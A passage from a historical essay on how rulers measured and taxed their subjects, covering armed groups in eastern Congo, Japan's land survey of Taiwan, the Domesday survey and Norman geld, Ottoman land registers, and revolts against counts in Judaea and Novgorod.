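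Sánchez de la Sierra used two price rises whose causes lay mostly outside Congo. In 2000, demand linked to a new Sony games console pushed the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006 and by 2012 was up to six times as high as before. A coltan miner may dig up 50 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out in bags of up to 75 kilograms, which nobody can hide at a roadblock. A gold miner produces between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, which he can hide by swallowing it.

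The armed groups adapted to this difference. Sánchez de la Sierra found that each roughly 2.7-fold rise in the coltan price (one unit on a logarithmic scale) made a tax at the exit of a coltan mine 6 percentage points more likely, and a stable monopoly of violence by an armed group there 7 points more likely. The gold price had no such effect on roadblock taxes. When it rose by the same proportion, armed groups became 12 points more likely to settle in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. Organised tax administrations and taxes on food markets each became 7 points more likely in those villages.

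The coltan boom had the opposite effect on village administration. Armed groups in coltan villages became 5 percentage points less likely to run a tax administration, or 8 points less likely when each organisation was compared only with itself, because coltan was easier to tax on the road. A group could therefore probably earn more during a boom while learning less about the people under its control, and its rising revenue would have wrongly suggested that its control was growing.

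One of these groups, the NDC-R, had built most of the collection chain by September 2017. It controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. Its officials took a census in each village, enlisted the chiefs, charged a monthly poll tax, issued tokens and carried out audits. This work required 2,377 fighters and administrators, about one for every 16 taxpayers, though many presumably had other duties.

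The study also bears on Levi's argument, because the surveyors asked households in Nord Kivu province whether they had considered each armed group legitimate. Households said yes in 75 per cent of cases for village militias and 17 per cent for groups from outside the area. Yet the village militias levied a poll tax in 85 per cent of the years they held a village, only slightly more often than the outside groups, which did so in 80 per cent. The outside groups ran a tax administration more often, in 68 per cent of years against 47 per cent. Perhaps rulers whom people reject need more officials to collect tax, but the outside groups also belonged to larger organisations, which may explain the difference.

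People remembered whether a tax had existed, but the surveyors did not record how much each household paid. The data show that armed groups followed the tax base from place to place, but not whether payments rose and fell with a miner's output, or who had fallen behind. Some of the memories were more than a decade old. Because the collectors were usually the soldiers or worked beside them, the study also cannot show whether anyone would have paid after the soldiers left.

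### Japan's land survey of Taiwan

Unlike the Congo data, the data for Taiwan include a government's own figures for land and money. Japan took the island from Qing China in 1895 and surveyed its farmland between 1898 and 1905. The results below come from the historian Wu Mi-cha's *A Preliminary Study on the Japanese Colonial Government's "Land Survey Project" in Taiwan* (2017). A jia is slightly less than a hectare. The last row is simple division.

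| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable land on record | 361,446 jia | 777,850 jia |
| Land tax in a year | 752,698 yen (1896) | 2,989,287 yen (1905) |
| Land tax per recorded jia | 2.08 yen | 3.84 yen |

Land tax revenue almost quadrupled. The recorded area grew 2.15 times and the tax per jia 1.85 times, so slightly more than half of the change came from finding land and the rest from taxing it more heavily. Most of the additional land was probably already being farmed but unrecorded. According to Taiwan Today, the surveyors found nearly twice as much land under cultivation as the records showed.

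Committees that included local people fixed the boundaries of each village and drew a sketch map. Landholders filled in a printed form with the location, area, type and owner of each plot and any rents due on it, and attached their deeds. They marked their plots with stakes bearing their names, and surveyors measured the land. The officials then graded it by yield and ease of farming, with ten grades each for rice paddies and dry fields, and set a fixed annual tax for each grade. By 1905 they had recorded 1,647,374 plots and filled 3,253 volumes with lists of taxpayers. From these volumes, they could work out what a named owner owed for a particular field.

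They met surprisingly little resistance. Landholders appealed the decisions on only 11,818 plots, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Wu attributes this largely to the government's generosity. It accepted the deeds that the Qing governor Liu Mingchuan had issued in his own survey about ten years earlier, and it later recognised people without papers who had worked or merely occupied the land. Any land that nobody declared became state property, so a farmer who hid his field from the tax collector risked losing it. Many Taiwanese therefore had good reasons to supply the information themselves, which is close to what Levi had in mind.

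The government also removed a layer of people between itself and the land. Much of the farmland carried a "large rent", which the person who controlled the plot owed to a superior holder. In 1904 the government abolished these rents and compensated the 39,799 holders with about 3.78 million yen, nearly all in bonds. The additional land tax covered that sum in less than two years. Wu reports that owners of all but the best rice land had a lighter burden after the change, because they no longer paid the large rent.

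The comparison with 1896 probably makes the survey look more effective than it was. In September 1895 Japan did not yet control more than half of the island, and collection may still have been poor a year later, so some of the increase could be due to the end of the fighting. Lin Wen-kai notes that taxable land and land tax also grew greatly after Liu's survey of 1886 to 1892, under the Qing. In *Development of Modern Governmentality in Taiwan*, Lin argues that Liu nevertheless left the old system of indirect government in place, and that only the Japanese registers, maps and land law established direct rule. If Lin is right, revenue from a survey could rise without a change in the form of government.

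The land tax was also only part of what Japan collected. The colonial government's monopolies on salt, camphor, opium, tobacco and alcohol eventually supplied two thirds of its direct revenue from the island, according to Taiwan Today. A monopoly can collect at a warehouse or a shop without knowing where the customer lives. Another Taiwan Today article credits the survey's maps and lists with helping to reduce crime and resistance, though it acknowledges that Japan's superior army also played a part. Because the army was active in the same years, it is hard to say how much the maps and lists contributed.

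Wu's totals do not show how much of each year's assessment went unpaid or how the tax responded to a bad harvest. They also leave out the mountains, since the survey dealt mainly with farmland on the plains. The evidence is better on how well the government kept its records up to date. In 1905 it opened a register of land rights to track later changes of ownership. The government charged a fee for registration, and heirs could keep their land without registering. By the end of that year, owners had registered only about 2.5 per cent of plots for reasons other than a sale or similar transaction. The register covered half of all plots in 1908 and 60 per cent in 1911, when the government finally told heirs to register within six months of a death.

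## What does the Domesday Book show about Norman control of England?

William the Conqueror ordered a full survey of England nineteen years after becoming king, whereas Japan began surveying Taiwan three years after taking the island. William could wait because he had inherited a working land tax, with its own lists and collectors, and had used it since his first winter as king. The results of his 1086 survey fill the two volumes of Domesday Book. Historians who use them as evidence of Norman control have to distinguish what the Normans built from what already existed.

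### A tax that began as tribute

The English called the land tax the geld. Officials charged it on the hide, a unit of assessment whose real size varied a good deal. At two shillings a hide, a landholder with five hides owed 10 shillings. A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence. *Danegeld* (Cohen, 2018), a history of the tax, traces it to the £10,000 that the English paid a Viking army in 991. By 1002 at the latest, the king was raising such tribute across the whole country, mainly through a land tax that villagers paid in silver.

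From 1014 the king used the same method to pay a Scandinavian fleet in his own service. The Danish ruler Cnut conquered England in 1016 and, according to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, took £82,500 in 1018. Some historians doubt that the country could have afforded so much. A foreign conqueror had therefore already used the system before William arrived.

William demanded a geld in December 1066 and another in December 1067. The chroniclers' word for these demands could mean some other tax, but Cohen thinks it probably meant a land tax. William did not yet control the North, and he was about to besiege rebels at Exeter when he made the second demand. Dating the conquest by its first tax would therefore put it several years too early. The chroniclers recorded only what the king demanded, which may have been much more than he received.

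Along with the tax, the Normans took over the shires, the smaller districts called hundreds, and the courts that met in both. They did something similar in Sicily later in the century, when they used Arabic tax records to help divide up the land.

### Seven months of work

The survey began at Gloucester at midwinter 1085. King Cnut IV of Denmark was planning to invade, and William had brought a large army over from northern France and lodged it with his barons, the lords who held land directly from him. The invasion never came, but the threat had brought the king and his leading landholders to England at the same time. *How and why was Domesday made?* (Baxter, 2020) reconstructs what they did next from a manuscript at Exeter containing working papers for Cornwall, Devon, Somerset, Dorset and Wiltshire.

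The survey's planners divided the country into seven circuits of neighbouring shires, each with two groups of commissioners. The first group collected the information and the second checked it. Bishop Robert of Hereford, who described the survey at the time, wrote that the second group went "as strangers into unfamiliar shires" and reported offenders to the king. A document from Worcester names four of the commissioners for the Worcester circuit. Between them they held manors in 24 shires, but only one held land in the circuit, and he had just two manors there.

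The commissioners had a list of questions to ask about every manor, the estate that was the survey's basic unit:

- What is the manor called, who held it under King Edward, and who holds it now?
- How many hides and ploughs does it have, and how many villagers, slaves and free men?
- How much wood, meadow and pasture is there, and how many mills and fisheries?
- What has anyone added or taken away, and what is the whole manor worth?

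The Domesday commissioners wanted answers about each manor for three dates: the time of King Edward, who died in January 1066; the time when William granted the manor; and the time of the survey. They also asked whether the manor could yield more than it did.

Royal officials could answer some of these questions by copying the old geld lists, which gave each manor's name, hides and holders. Each baron then came by appointment, bringing his men and his own records, and scribes added what he told them about ploughs, people and value. A baron who failed to account for a manor could lose it. The resulting draft was arranged by hundred, as the geld was. Baxter calculates that a dozen scribes could have written the south-western draft in 26 days, with three weeks for travel, and finished before Easter on 5 April. He acknowledges that this proves only that the timetable was possible.

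The second group of commissioners took the draft to the shire courts between Easter and Whitsun. Clerks presumably read it aloud in French and English. The sheriff, the barons, the men of the hundred, and the priest, reeve and six villagers from each village gave evidence on oath, so tens of thousands of people may have taken part. The juries generally contained as many Englishmen as Frenchmen. Most of the surviving testimony concerns who held a manor and whether anyone had added land to it or taken land away.

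The commissioners recorded disputes but seldom settled them. In one exception, they took the manor of Werrington from the abbot of Tavistock after English jurors testified that it had not belonged to the abbey on the day King Edward died.

In early summer about 20 scribes recopied the south-western entries, regrouping them under each baron's name. The scribes had trained in northern France or Flanders, so the Normans had imported clerks even where they inherited the lists. They were probably working towards 1 August, when the king met his landholders at Salisbury. According to the *Chronicle*, all landholders of any account, whichever lord they served, bowed to him and swore loyalty to him against all other men.

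Baxter, following the historian James Holt, thinks the barons did homage at Salisbury for the estates the scribes had just recorded. The *Chronicle* does not connect the oath with the survey, and other historians interpret the oath differently. But Holt's view would explain why the barons helped compile figures that the king could use to demand more from them. Many had acquired their land piecemeal over twenty disorderly years, and few had royal documents for all of it. In return for their help, they got a written record of their title, which witnesses had confirmed in public.

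It is less clear how far William had controlled the taking of land in those twenty years. Robin Fleming describes a land rush in which new lords took well over half of the transferred land in some regions without proper authority. Baxter thinks that share is far too high. In the three shires whose lists of disputed land survive in the Exeter manuscript, such land made up about 7 per cent of the total value, and he suggests roughly 10 per cent to allow for unreported cases. If Fleming is right, the barons took much of England for themselves and William recorded the result afterwards. Baxter's figure is better evidence for the south-west, but it comes from courts where the new lords were powerful, and villagers may have thought it unwise to accuse them.

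One scribe then spent about a year condensing the returns into the larger volume, Great Domesday. Lewis (2025) identifies him as Gerard, who later became archbishop of York. He never added the three eastern shires, probably because William died in September 1087, so they remain in the smaller volume.

According to *The Domesday Inheritance*, a lecture by the historian David Roffe, the two books contain more than 30,000 entries and describe about 13,600 communities. They do not describe London, Winchester or the far north beyond the River Tees, so they cannot show how much control William had on his northern frontier, where he had faced some of his worst resistance.

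### What could the king learn about one manor?

Lewis translates part of the Exeter manuscript's entry for Cosawes, a manor in west Cornwall. Richard fitzTurolf held it from the count of Mortain, the king's half-brother. The manor had 20 bordars (tenants with smallholdings), 12 slaves, 20 unbroken mares, 17 cattle, 13 pigs and 240 wethers (castrated male sheep kept for wool). There were 60 acres of wood, and the pasture was five leagues long and two wide, or about seven and a half miles by three. Cosawes was worth 40 shillings a year, down from 100 when the count received it.

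An official who had never been to Cornwall could see from this that the manor had lost 60 per cent of its value, and could ask the count why. If the count died or rebelled, the king could take over Cosawes with the count's other estates and check whether any sheep were missing.

The official would have been wise to treat the 40 shillings with caution. It was an estimate of what the lord could expect to receive in a year, and most such details came from lords or their stewards, who had a reason to keep the figures low. The shire courts heard little evidence about values, so the king probably had better information about who held Cosawes than about what it was worth. The scribe, who may have been Gerard, also left out the livestock when he shortened the entries for Great Domesday.

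The entry gives the number of bordars and slaves but not their names, so an English collector who wanted a shilling from one of the 20 bordars would have had to ask somebody at the manor to identify him. The Japanese tax lists for Taiwan, by contrast, named the person who owed the tax on each field.

### The tax accounts in the same manuscript

The Exeter manuscript also contains accounts of a geld that officials collected in 1085–86, during the survey. The rate was six shillings a hide, three times what Cohen thinks was normal. The king and his barons paid nothing on their demesne, the land they kept in their own hands, so the tax fell on their tenants and on the peasants.

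For each hundred, the clerks wrote down the total number of hides and subtracted the exempt ones. The remainder should have equalled the hides on which tax had been paid plus those on which it had not, after allowances for the collectors' expenses. The next table uses Baxter's percentages and a round figure of 10,000 hides for the five shires. The sums of money are the number of hides multiplied by the rate per hide.

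| | Hides | Geld at six shillings a hide |
|---|---|---|
| All land in the accounts | 10,000 | £3,000 |
| Exempt demesne (32%) | 3,200 | £960 |
| Land that owed geld | 6,800 | £2,040 |
| Paid before Easter (85%) | 5,780 | £1,734 |
| Paid or accounted for after an inquiry (96%) | 6,528 | £1,958 |

Oxford University Press's *Getting Domesday done* (2021) reports without qualification that the king collected 96 per cent of what he demanded. Baxter's article is more cautious. The 96 per cent comes from Wiltshire, the only shire with accounts from successive stages of the work, and it includes geld that officials had "accounted for", which need not mean that they had the money. The 85 per cent figure is safer, and still impressive for a government that moved silver by packhorse.

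The manuscript also contains a copy of a receipt for Somerset. The treasury at Winchester had received £509. The men who carried it had an allowance of 40 shillings and had spent another 9 shillings and 8 pence on packhorses, a scribe, leather money bags and sealing wax. They had also received 51 shillings and 3 pence that did not reach the king. They could not explain where it had gone, and pledged to repay it. The missing money was only about half of one per cent of what arrived, but the treasury noticed it and knew whom to ask, which shows strong control over the last stage of collection.

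Under an old law, a landholder who failed to pay his geld could lose his land to anyone who paid it for him, and Cohen finds signs that the custom continued under William. At Libury in Hertfordshire, the sheriff Peter de Valognes seized a small holding from one of the king's free tenants for unpaid geld and added it to his own estates. During the survey, the men of the hundred testified that the land had never owed geld, so the king's officials learned that the king's own sheriff had used the tax to rob one of the king's tenants.

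The geld could be heavy. The manuscript summarises the land that one baron, Miles Crispin, held in Wiltshire. He had 15 manors with a little over 70 hides, worth £59 10s. a year. He kept 23 hides himself, worth £24, and his men held the rest. If his 23 hides were exempt, the others owed about £14 4s. in geld on land worth £35 10s., or 40 per cent of its annual value. The peasants paid part of this from produce that the valuation excludes, so the tax took a smaller share of everything they grew. Even so, the king could apparently demand a great deal without sending in an army.

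These payments depended on the number of hides, which earlier kings had assigned to whole districts in round quotas and lowered for favourites. Even if Cosawes had really lost three fifths of its value, its geld would not have fallen unless somebody changed its assessment. The accounts are good evidence that William's officials could find the people responsible for a fixed charge and make them pay, but not that anyone adjusted the charge to what people could afford.

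### The king's own estates

The survey put the income due to the king from his own manors and boroughs at about £17,800 a year. This was roughly a fifth of all the landed wealth in Domesday Book, and far more than an ordinary geld would bring in. Much of it reached him through reeves and sheriffs who had agreed to pay a fixed rent. A note in a blank space after the list of the king's manors in Devon records that a man named Baldwin owed £375 a year for the former earls' lands.

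Such a fixed rent resembles the tribute of the 40 invented lords. The *Chronicle* complained that William let his land to the highest bidder and "did not care how sinfully the reeves had got it from poor men". The survey allowed the king's officials to check a reeve's rent against the ploughs, tenants and mills on the manor, but there is little evidence of how often they did so.

A sheriff could also fall behind with the rent. The earliest surviving pipe roll, the treasury's yearly record of what people owed and paid, covers 1129–30, when William's son Henry I was king. It is the only document that gives a Norman king's English revenue in detail. The figures below are Baxter's.

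| Source of income, 1129–30 | Paid into the treasury | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Royal estates, boroughs and forests | £8,450 | 37% |
| Rights over landholders, such as fees from heirs | £7,531 | 33% |
| Courts and the sale of offices | £3,888 | 17% |
| Taxes, including £2,458 of geld | £3,155 | 14% |

About a fifth of the revenue from the royal estates was still outstanding in 1130. The geld collectors in the south-west had done better in 1086, when 15 per cent was unpaid at Easter and perhaps 4 per cent in the end. The comparison is rough because the figures are more than forty years apart and cover different areas. But Cohen found that geld also went unpaid on a large scale on royal manors in 1086. The king may have had more trouble collecting from the men who managed his own land, whom he had the right to dismiss, than from other people's tenants.

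Unpaid debts could help a king control his barons. Henry drew nearly half of his income directly from leading landholders, who promised him money for inheritances, marriages, offices and favourable judgments. Many of them were in debt to him at any given time. He could call in a debt at once, let the man pay slowly, or forgive it as a reward. A baron who owed £100 that the king could demand at any time had a strong reason to behave, so Henry might have had more control over such men by leaving their debts uncollected than by collecting them.

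### What was the survey for?

Historians disagree about why William ordered the survey, and what its success would prove depends on his reason. J. H. Round argued in the 1890s that the king wanted to reassess the geld, and that the drafts arranged by hundred were meant for that. F. W. Maitland went further and called Domesday Book itself "a tax book, a geld book". If either was right, the survey should be judged by whether it changed what taxpayers owed, and by that standard it seems to have failed.

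Baxter agrees with Round that an official could have used the drafts, which listed each manor's hides and value side by side, to spot manors that paid too little. He points out that governments in Byzantium, Egypt and China were using surveys this way at around the same time. But *Domesday and the Geld*, a chapter of *Making Domesday* by Baxter, Crick and Lewis (2025), concedes that no reassessment took place. Baxter attributes this to William's sudden death and the long period of political trouble that followed. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether William could have carried out the reform, since a landholder who had been glad to have his title confirmed might have objected to a higher tax.

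In the 1940s Vivian Galbraith rejected the idea that Domesday Book was made for the geld. The book lists land by baron, so a collector working through a hundred would have had to search many separate chapters. Galbraith thought the king wanted it to manage his own estates and to exploit his rights over the barons. When a baron died, for example, the treasury could look up everything he had held, take it into the king's hands and decide what to charge the heir. If Galbraith was right, it does not matter that nobody reassessed the geld, and the survey is strong evidence of control over the great landholders but much weaker evidence of control over villagers. The pipe roll gives his view some support, since Henry's rights over landholders brought in three times as much as the geld.

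Sally Harvey puts more weight on the king's officials, arguing that the survey was partly an attempt to hold them to account. That would make cases like the one at Libury central to it. She has also suggested that the book's estimates of how many ploughs each manor had land for were a new basis for taxation, which the government soon abandoned. Cohen finds no direct evidence for this. If it were true, it would count against Norman control, because the king would have worked out a new assessment but failed to impose it.

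Reviews in History's *Domesday*, a review of Roffe's study, sets out his case for treating the survey and the book separately. In his account, William was short of money because of the invasion threat and wanted to find and tax the barons' exempt demesne, and the barons bargained for lighter obligations in return. Roffe thinks officials compiled the book after 1088 for William's son, William II, whose barons had just rebelled. If so, the survey shows a king who could collect information but had to negotiate over its use, and the book is evidence about a different reign. The reviewer finds the idea of several separate records persuasive but thinks the late date rests on weak evidence, chiefly two entries that give a baron the title of earl and may be scribal errors. Roffe also argues that some oddities in the Yorkshire entries come from a scribe who was still learning to abbreviate, rather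 than from the damage William's army had done there. A thin entry is therefore poor evidence that the king had lost control of a place.

Baxter argues that the planners wanted separate records for different kinds of income: the drafts for the geld, the lists by baron for the royal estates and the king's rights over landholders, and the lists of disputes for the courts. This fits the Exeter manuscript better than any single purpose does, but it also makes failure harder to detect, because a survey with many purposes can usually be called a success in one of them. *Making Domesday* says that the survey immediately changed the politics of land, and that it was an early case of a regime using systematic statistics to dominate a conquered people. The evidence for the first claim is good with regard to title to land. By August 1086 William had a written account of who held most of the country,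 and his leading landholders had helped him to make it.

The Normans mainly changed who held land and title. They did not invent the hides, the hundreds or the geld, and a high rate of payment in 1086 partly reflects habits formed over several generations under English kings. But to keep the inherited system working, William had to update the lists while nearly all the great landholders changed, and find collectors who would send on the money. His control looks most convincing after he left for Normandy in the autumn of 1086, because the scribes carried on with the book and his sons went on levying the geld even though he never returned.

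### Could a twelfth-century king tax regularly?

Mann's statement that no European state could tax regularly in the twelfth century does not fit England under Henry I. A fragment of a pipe roll from 1123 and the roll of 1129–30 both show a geld of two shillings a hide. The chronicler Henry of Huntingdon wrote, no later than 1141, that kings before Stephen had collected that sum every year. Cohen concludes that William probably levied a geld annually and that his sons did so in most years. The evidence is patchy, since chroniclers seldom mentioned a tax unless it was unusually heavy, but the two rolls and Henry of Huntingdon give the same rate, which makes a regular tax more likely than an occasional one.

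Mann's estimate that the strongest state took less than 2 per cent of what its society produced is harder to test. If the king's £17,800 was a fifth of the landed wealth in Domesday Book, the total was about £89,000. That was what lords expected to receive, and the country produced more. Henry received £23,000 in 1129–30. For that to be under 2 per cent, England would have had to produce more than £1.15 million a year, about 13 times the Domesday total, which seems far too much. But most of Henry's money came from his estates, courts and rights over landholders. His taxes came to £3,155, which would be under 2 per cent if the country produced more than about £158,000. Mann's figure may therefore hold for taxation, but it badly understates what an English king could collect.

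England was unusual, and Mann's generalisation works better for continental western Europe. Cohen cites the historian Chris Wickham's finding that taxation there did not really recover from the fall of Rome until the late twelfth century. The generalisation also works better for England later in the twelfth century. King Stephen promised to give up the geld for good but apparently still levied it in the areas he controlled during the civil war. Henry II collected it only twice, the last time in 1162. Cohen connects its decline with the growth of other taxes and of the king's income from landholders, which were becoming more important than the old charge on the hide.

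## What happened when conquerors sent officials to count their subjects?

William surveyed England once, and his sons did not repeat the survey. The Ottoman sultans, who built an empire in south-eastern Europe and the Middle East from the fourteenth century, surveyed their provinces repeatedly. According to the historical geographer Gümüşçü, their officials normally started immediately after a conquest and returned every 20 to 30 years. The Turkish name for such a survey was *tahrir*, which means writing down or registering.

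The surveys belonged to the second of Inalcik's two stages of conquest, when the sultan replaced a vassal dynasty with direct rule. He then assigned the country's revenues to cavalrymen in grants called timars. Each holder kept the taxes he collected from one or more villages, and in return he fought for the sultan, bringing armed followers if his timar was large. Much of what the peasants paid therefore never reached the treasury, so its receipts would be a poor measure of how far the sultan's rule extended, and the registers are a better one.

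Sultan Bayezid I, who came to the throne in 1389, tried to hurry the process. He drove out vassal dynasties in a few quick campaigns and replaced Anatolian nobles with his own slaves. Popular chronicles contain bitter complaints about his registers. Inalcik thinks this forceful policy was the real cause of the empire's collapse in 1402, when the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated Bayezid, though Timur's army surely contributed. The registers in the capital survived the collapse. They guaranteed the titles of the men to whom Bayezid had given timars, so those men had a strong interest in bringing the lost provinces back under an Ottoman sultan.

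### How an Ottoman survey worked

Before the main army left a conquered country, it put small garrisons in the important fortresses and often demolished the others so that local lords could not use them. Each district had a governor, who commanded the timar-holders, and a judge, who decided legal matters independently of him.

Two decrees of 1575 set out what the surveyors had to do in eastern Anatolia. The region had been Ottoman for about sixty years by then, but Inalcik thinks a first survey followed much the same procedure.

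The sultan appointed a commissioner and a clerk, who could each collect one akçe, a small silver coin, from every household to cover his expenses. The commissioner first assembled a district's timar-holders and told them to hand over their documents, including the sultan's grants, extracts from earlier registers and statements of what particular taxes brought in. He then went from village to village, recording fields, vineyards and orchards and checking them against the previous register. Each timar-holder had to bring the adults from his villages before the commissioner, who wrote down their names. Gümüşçü mentions only males. The local judge helped and supervised the commissioner.

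The commissioner also reported how people in each place customarily paid taxes, and at what rates. Once the sultan approved these customs, they went on the first page of the register as the province's tax law. The Ottomans therefore began by collecting many of the same dues as the rulers before them, as the Normans had done with the geld.

A survey produced several books, two of which were the work of the judges:

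| Book | Contents |
|---|---|
| Detailed register | The taxpayers by name, and the taxes due from each source |
| Summary register | Who received the revenue of each place |
| Register of foundations | Revenue set aside for mosques, schools, bridges and other charities |
| Poll-tax register (judges) | Adult non-Muslims, who owed a special tax |
| Emergency-tax register (judges) | Liability for extraordinary levies |

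The sultan examined the detailed register and confirmed it. One copy then stayed in the central archive, and another went back to the province.

The surveyors checked the soldiers as closely as the peasants. A timar-holder had to give up his papers and let an outsider question the people who paid him. The commissioner also listed the holder's armed followers, and the government then redistributed the timars. All timar grants lapsed when a sultan died. Mann described how agents come to treat a ruler's resources as their own, and these rules made that harder. The registers are weaker evidence of what people paid, because they recorded estimates of what each place should yield.

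### How soon did the surveyors arrive?

| Territory | Start of direct Ottoman control | First known detailed survey |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Anatolia | About 1515 | 1518 |
| Bozok, in central Anatolia | 1522 | 1527–29 |
| Kirkuk, in Iraq | Campaign began in 1534 | Two surveys by 1560 |
| Cyprus | 1571 | 1572 |

The dates for Kirkuk come from TKGM, Turkey's land registry authority. Where the first survey has a firm date, it came between one and seven years after the conquest, compared with nineteen in England. Gümüşçü explains that the Ottomans surveyed promptly partly to establish their sovereignty officially. A survey was therefore a claim to rule as well as evidence of it. Surveyors took armed guards where they expected trouble.

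They also needed local help. The clerks who worked on the Albanian register of 1431 included Dimo, Yorgi and Zaganuz son of Mankole, whom Inalcik identifies as Christians or converts.

An Ottoman register could also leave the old powers in place. In Karaman, the principality around Konya, most of the native aristocracy kept their positions after the annexation. Tribal chiefs received the taxes of their own tribes as timars. The register listed such a chief as a soldier living on income granted by the sultan, but his tribesmen kept paying him. Inalcik thinks this was the only way to establish Ottoman rule there. Ottoman rule began to make a practical difference when the government gave the next generation timars in other provinces, where they had no tribe to support them. In neighbouring Dulkadir, 35 of the 155 timar-holders in one register came from Karaman.

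### Why did the Albanians revolt?

Ottoman officials assessed part of southern Albania under Bayezid, and had assessed the area north of it by 1421. Inalcik thinks they did so almost immediately after each conquest. The revolt that began with the survey of 1431 therefore does not show that the Ottomans had ruled the country only in name until then, although they may have had little control over the mountains.

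The survey was part of a large transfer of land. Between 1415 and 1430 the government had given timars in Albania to men it deported from Anatolia. By 1431 the country had 335 timar-holders, including 60 Christians from the old military gentry. Local lords could keep most of their estates as timars, but they had to give up some land and their special feudal rights, and the greatest families lost the most. Inalcik considers this the main reason for the prolonged resistance under Skanderbeg.

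Some of the same families benefited from Ottoman rule. Hamza Bey, from Skanderbeg's own Kastrioti dynasty, converted to Islam and governed Albania for the sultan. The survey forced each lord to choose between accepting a smaller, revocable grant and fighting for what he had held before, so the conflict was not simply between Albanians and Ottomans. Inalcik gives no figures showing whether peasants also paid more.

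### The Bozok rising of 1526

Bozok, a plateau around the modern city of Yozgat, belonged to Dulkadir, whose princes were Ottoman vassals. Dulkadir's last prince, Ali Bey, had defeated two rebels on the sultan's behalf. Sultan Süleyman nevertheless ordered a land survey of Ali Bey's territory on the advice of the vizier Ferhad Pasha, according to Görtan (2024) in *Rural Order, Revolt and Messianism in the Early Sixteenth Century Anatolia*. Ali Bey protested. Chroniclers claimed that he killed the surveyors, but the historian İsmail Hami Danişmend thought Ferhad had made this up. In June 1522 Ferhad had Ali Bey executed. The sultan's government then took over an income that Görtan puts at about two million akçes a year and confiscated the fiefs of many of Ali Bey's followers.

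Four years later the people of Bozok rebelled, though accounts of the cause differ. Görtan thinks the revolt began after the grain harvest among the Söklen, a group of semi-nomadic clans, who asked a local dervish to settle their dispute with the judge and the tax assessors over the size of the grain tithe. The officials' men beat the dervish and shaved off his beard, and the clansmen then killed the judge and the assessors and stormed the governor's house. Bacqué-Grammont, in *1527 Anadolu İsyanı Hakkında Yayınlanmamış Bir Rapor*, places the first outbreak further south, in Cilicia, where a census officer compiling the tax registers assessed people's land arbitrarily. When an old man objected, the officer had his beard cut, and the rising that followed spread to Bozok. In both accounts, the revolt grew out of a dispute over an official's assessment.

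The sixteenth-century writer Mevlana İsa gave a different reason. He reported that Süleyman had ordered the Bozok tribes to move to newly conquered land in the Balkans, and that they killed the officials who came to persuade them. His account is plausible, since the Ottomans did deport whole communities. If he was right, the tribes were trying to keep their homes as well as their grain.

The rebels killed the governor of Bozok on 20 August 1526, while Süleyman and his army were on campaign in Hungary. Süleyman heard the news only on 8 October, seven weeks later, according to Bacqué-Grammont. By then the rebels had also killed the governor-general of Karaman and fatally wounded another at Sivas. Troops from Diyarbakır, far to the east, finally broke up the rebel force. The government had kept a judge, assessors and a governor in Bozok for four years, but it could not protect them when the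 revolt came.

The government did not lower taxes after its victory, and in some places it raised them. Officials also refused to correct the list of taxpayers, so the survivors had to pay the share of those who had died or fled. If 30 of the 100 taxpayers in a clan were missing, for example, the other 70 would each owe 43 per cent more.

A wider revolt followed in 1527 under Kalender, the head of a famous dervish lodge. His followers defeated an Ottoman army on 8 June. The grand vizier, İbrahim Pasha, then stopped relying on force alone and promised the chiefs and former fief-holders of Dulkadir to restore their fiefs and privileges. They abandoned Kalender, who was dead two weeks later.

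The first detailed survey came only after this bargain. Görtan dates it to late 1527 and 1528, and Gülten (2019), in *Osmanlı Anadolu’sunda Bir İskân Hikâyesi*, to 1529. The government had already listed the timar-holders of Zamantu, another part of Dulkadir, in about 1524, so it had shared out the revenue there before fully listing the people who owed it. No members of the Ağcalu tribe held timars in that list. By about 1528 at least twelve did, and one of them held the largest in the district, worth 22,074 akçes a year. Later orders reserved the region's timars for local men. Many of the taxes the survey recorded now belonged to the chiefs whose support the government had needed.

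Officials gradually changed how they recorded the people of Bozok. In 1529 they listed them by tribe and clan. They counted only nine places as villages until 1542, but 716 in 1556. Gülten shows that people had already been living in many of these places, which earlier clerks had called pastures, winter quarters or seasonal fields. The number of registered men rose by only 11 per cent, from 22,607 to 25,145. Much of the apparent settlement was a change in how clerks classified places, but this change still made people easier to find, because an official could now look for a taxpayer in a named village.

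### Judaea and Novgorod

Judaea also passed from a vassal dynasty to direct Roman rule. Pompey had taken Jerusalem in 63 BC, but client rulers governed for most of the next seven decades. In AD 6 the emperor Augustus banished the last of them in Judaea, Archelaus, and Quirinius, the governor of Syria, came to assess the inhabitants' property. Almost ninety years later, the historian Josephus wrote in his *Jewish Antiquities* that people were angry at first but that the high priest Joazar persuaded most of them to declare what they owned. A man named Judas and a Pharisee named Zadok called the assessment slavery and urged a revolt. Judaeans had already paid taxes to Herod and Archelaus, but Judas objected to having a Roman master. It is hard to judge how many people followed him, since Josephus blamed his movement for the much larger war that began in AD 66 and had reason to exaggerate its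 importance.

The Mongols overran most of Rus', the group of principalities from which Russia and Ukraine later developed, between 1237 and 1240. They counted the people of its north-eastern lands in 1257. They had never captured Novgorod, a rich trading city in the north-west, but their envoys arrived there that year to demand a tithe and customs duties. According to the *Novgorod First Chronicle*, the townspeople gave the envoys presents for the khan and sent them home.

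Two years later the city, which the Mongols had never stormed, agreed to a count after hearing that a Mongol army was ready to march. When the officials arrived, there was so much unrest that they needed guards from the Russian prince, Alexander Nevsky, to keep them alive. The common people refused to be counted, while the leading landowners wanted to give way. The chronicler accused these landowners of making the burden light for themselves and heavy for the poor. The Mongols eventually rode through the streets writing down the houses, and then they left.

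### What does a revolt against a count show?

Novgorod is the clearest case in which a count revealed that a conqueror had ruled only in name. The khan could threaten the city from a distance, but he had nobody inside it who could tell him how many houses there were. The Ottomans already had officials in Bozok, and the Romans had dominated Judaea's ruling family for decades, so the counts there replaced one kind of control with another.

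A revolt after a count does not necessarily mean that taxes went up. Suppose a village pays its lord 100 coins a year, and he keeps 60 and passes 40 to the ruler. The ruler's officials count the village and demand 90 coins, paid directly to them. The villagers are 10 coins better off and the ruler's income more than doubles, but the lord loses his 60 coins and may call the village to arms. If the officials demand 100 coins and the lord secretly goes on taking 40, the villagers pay 140 and have their own reason to fight. To tell these cases apart, a historian would need to know what the same households paid before and after the count, and to whom.

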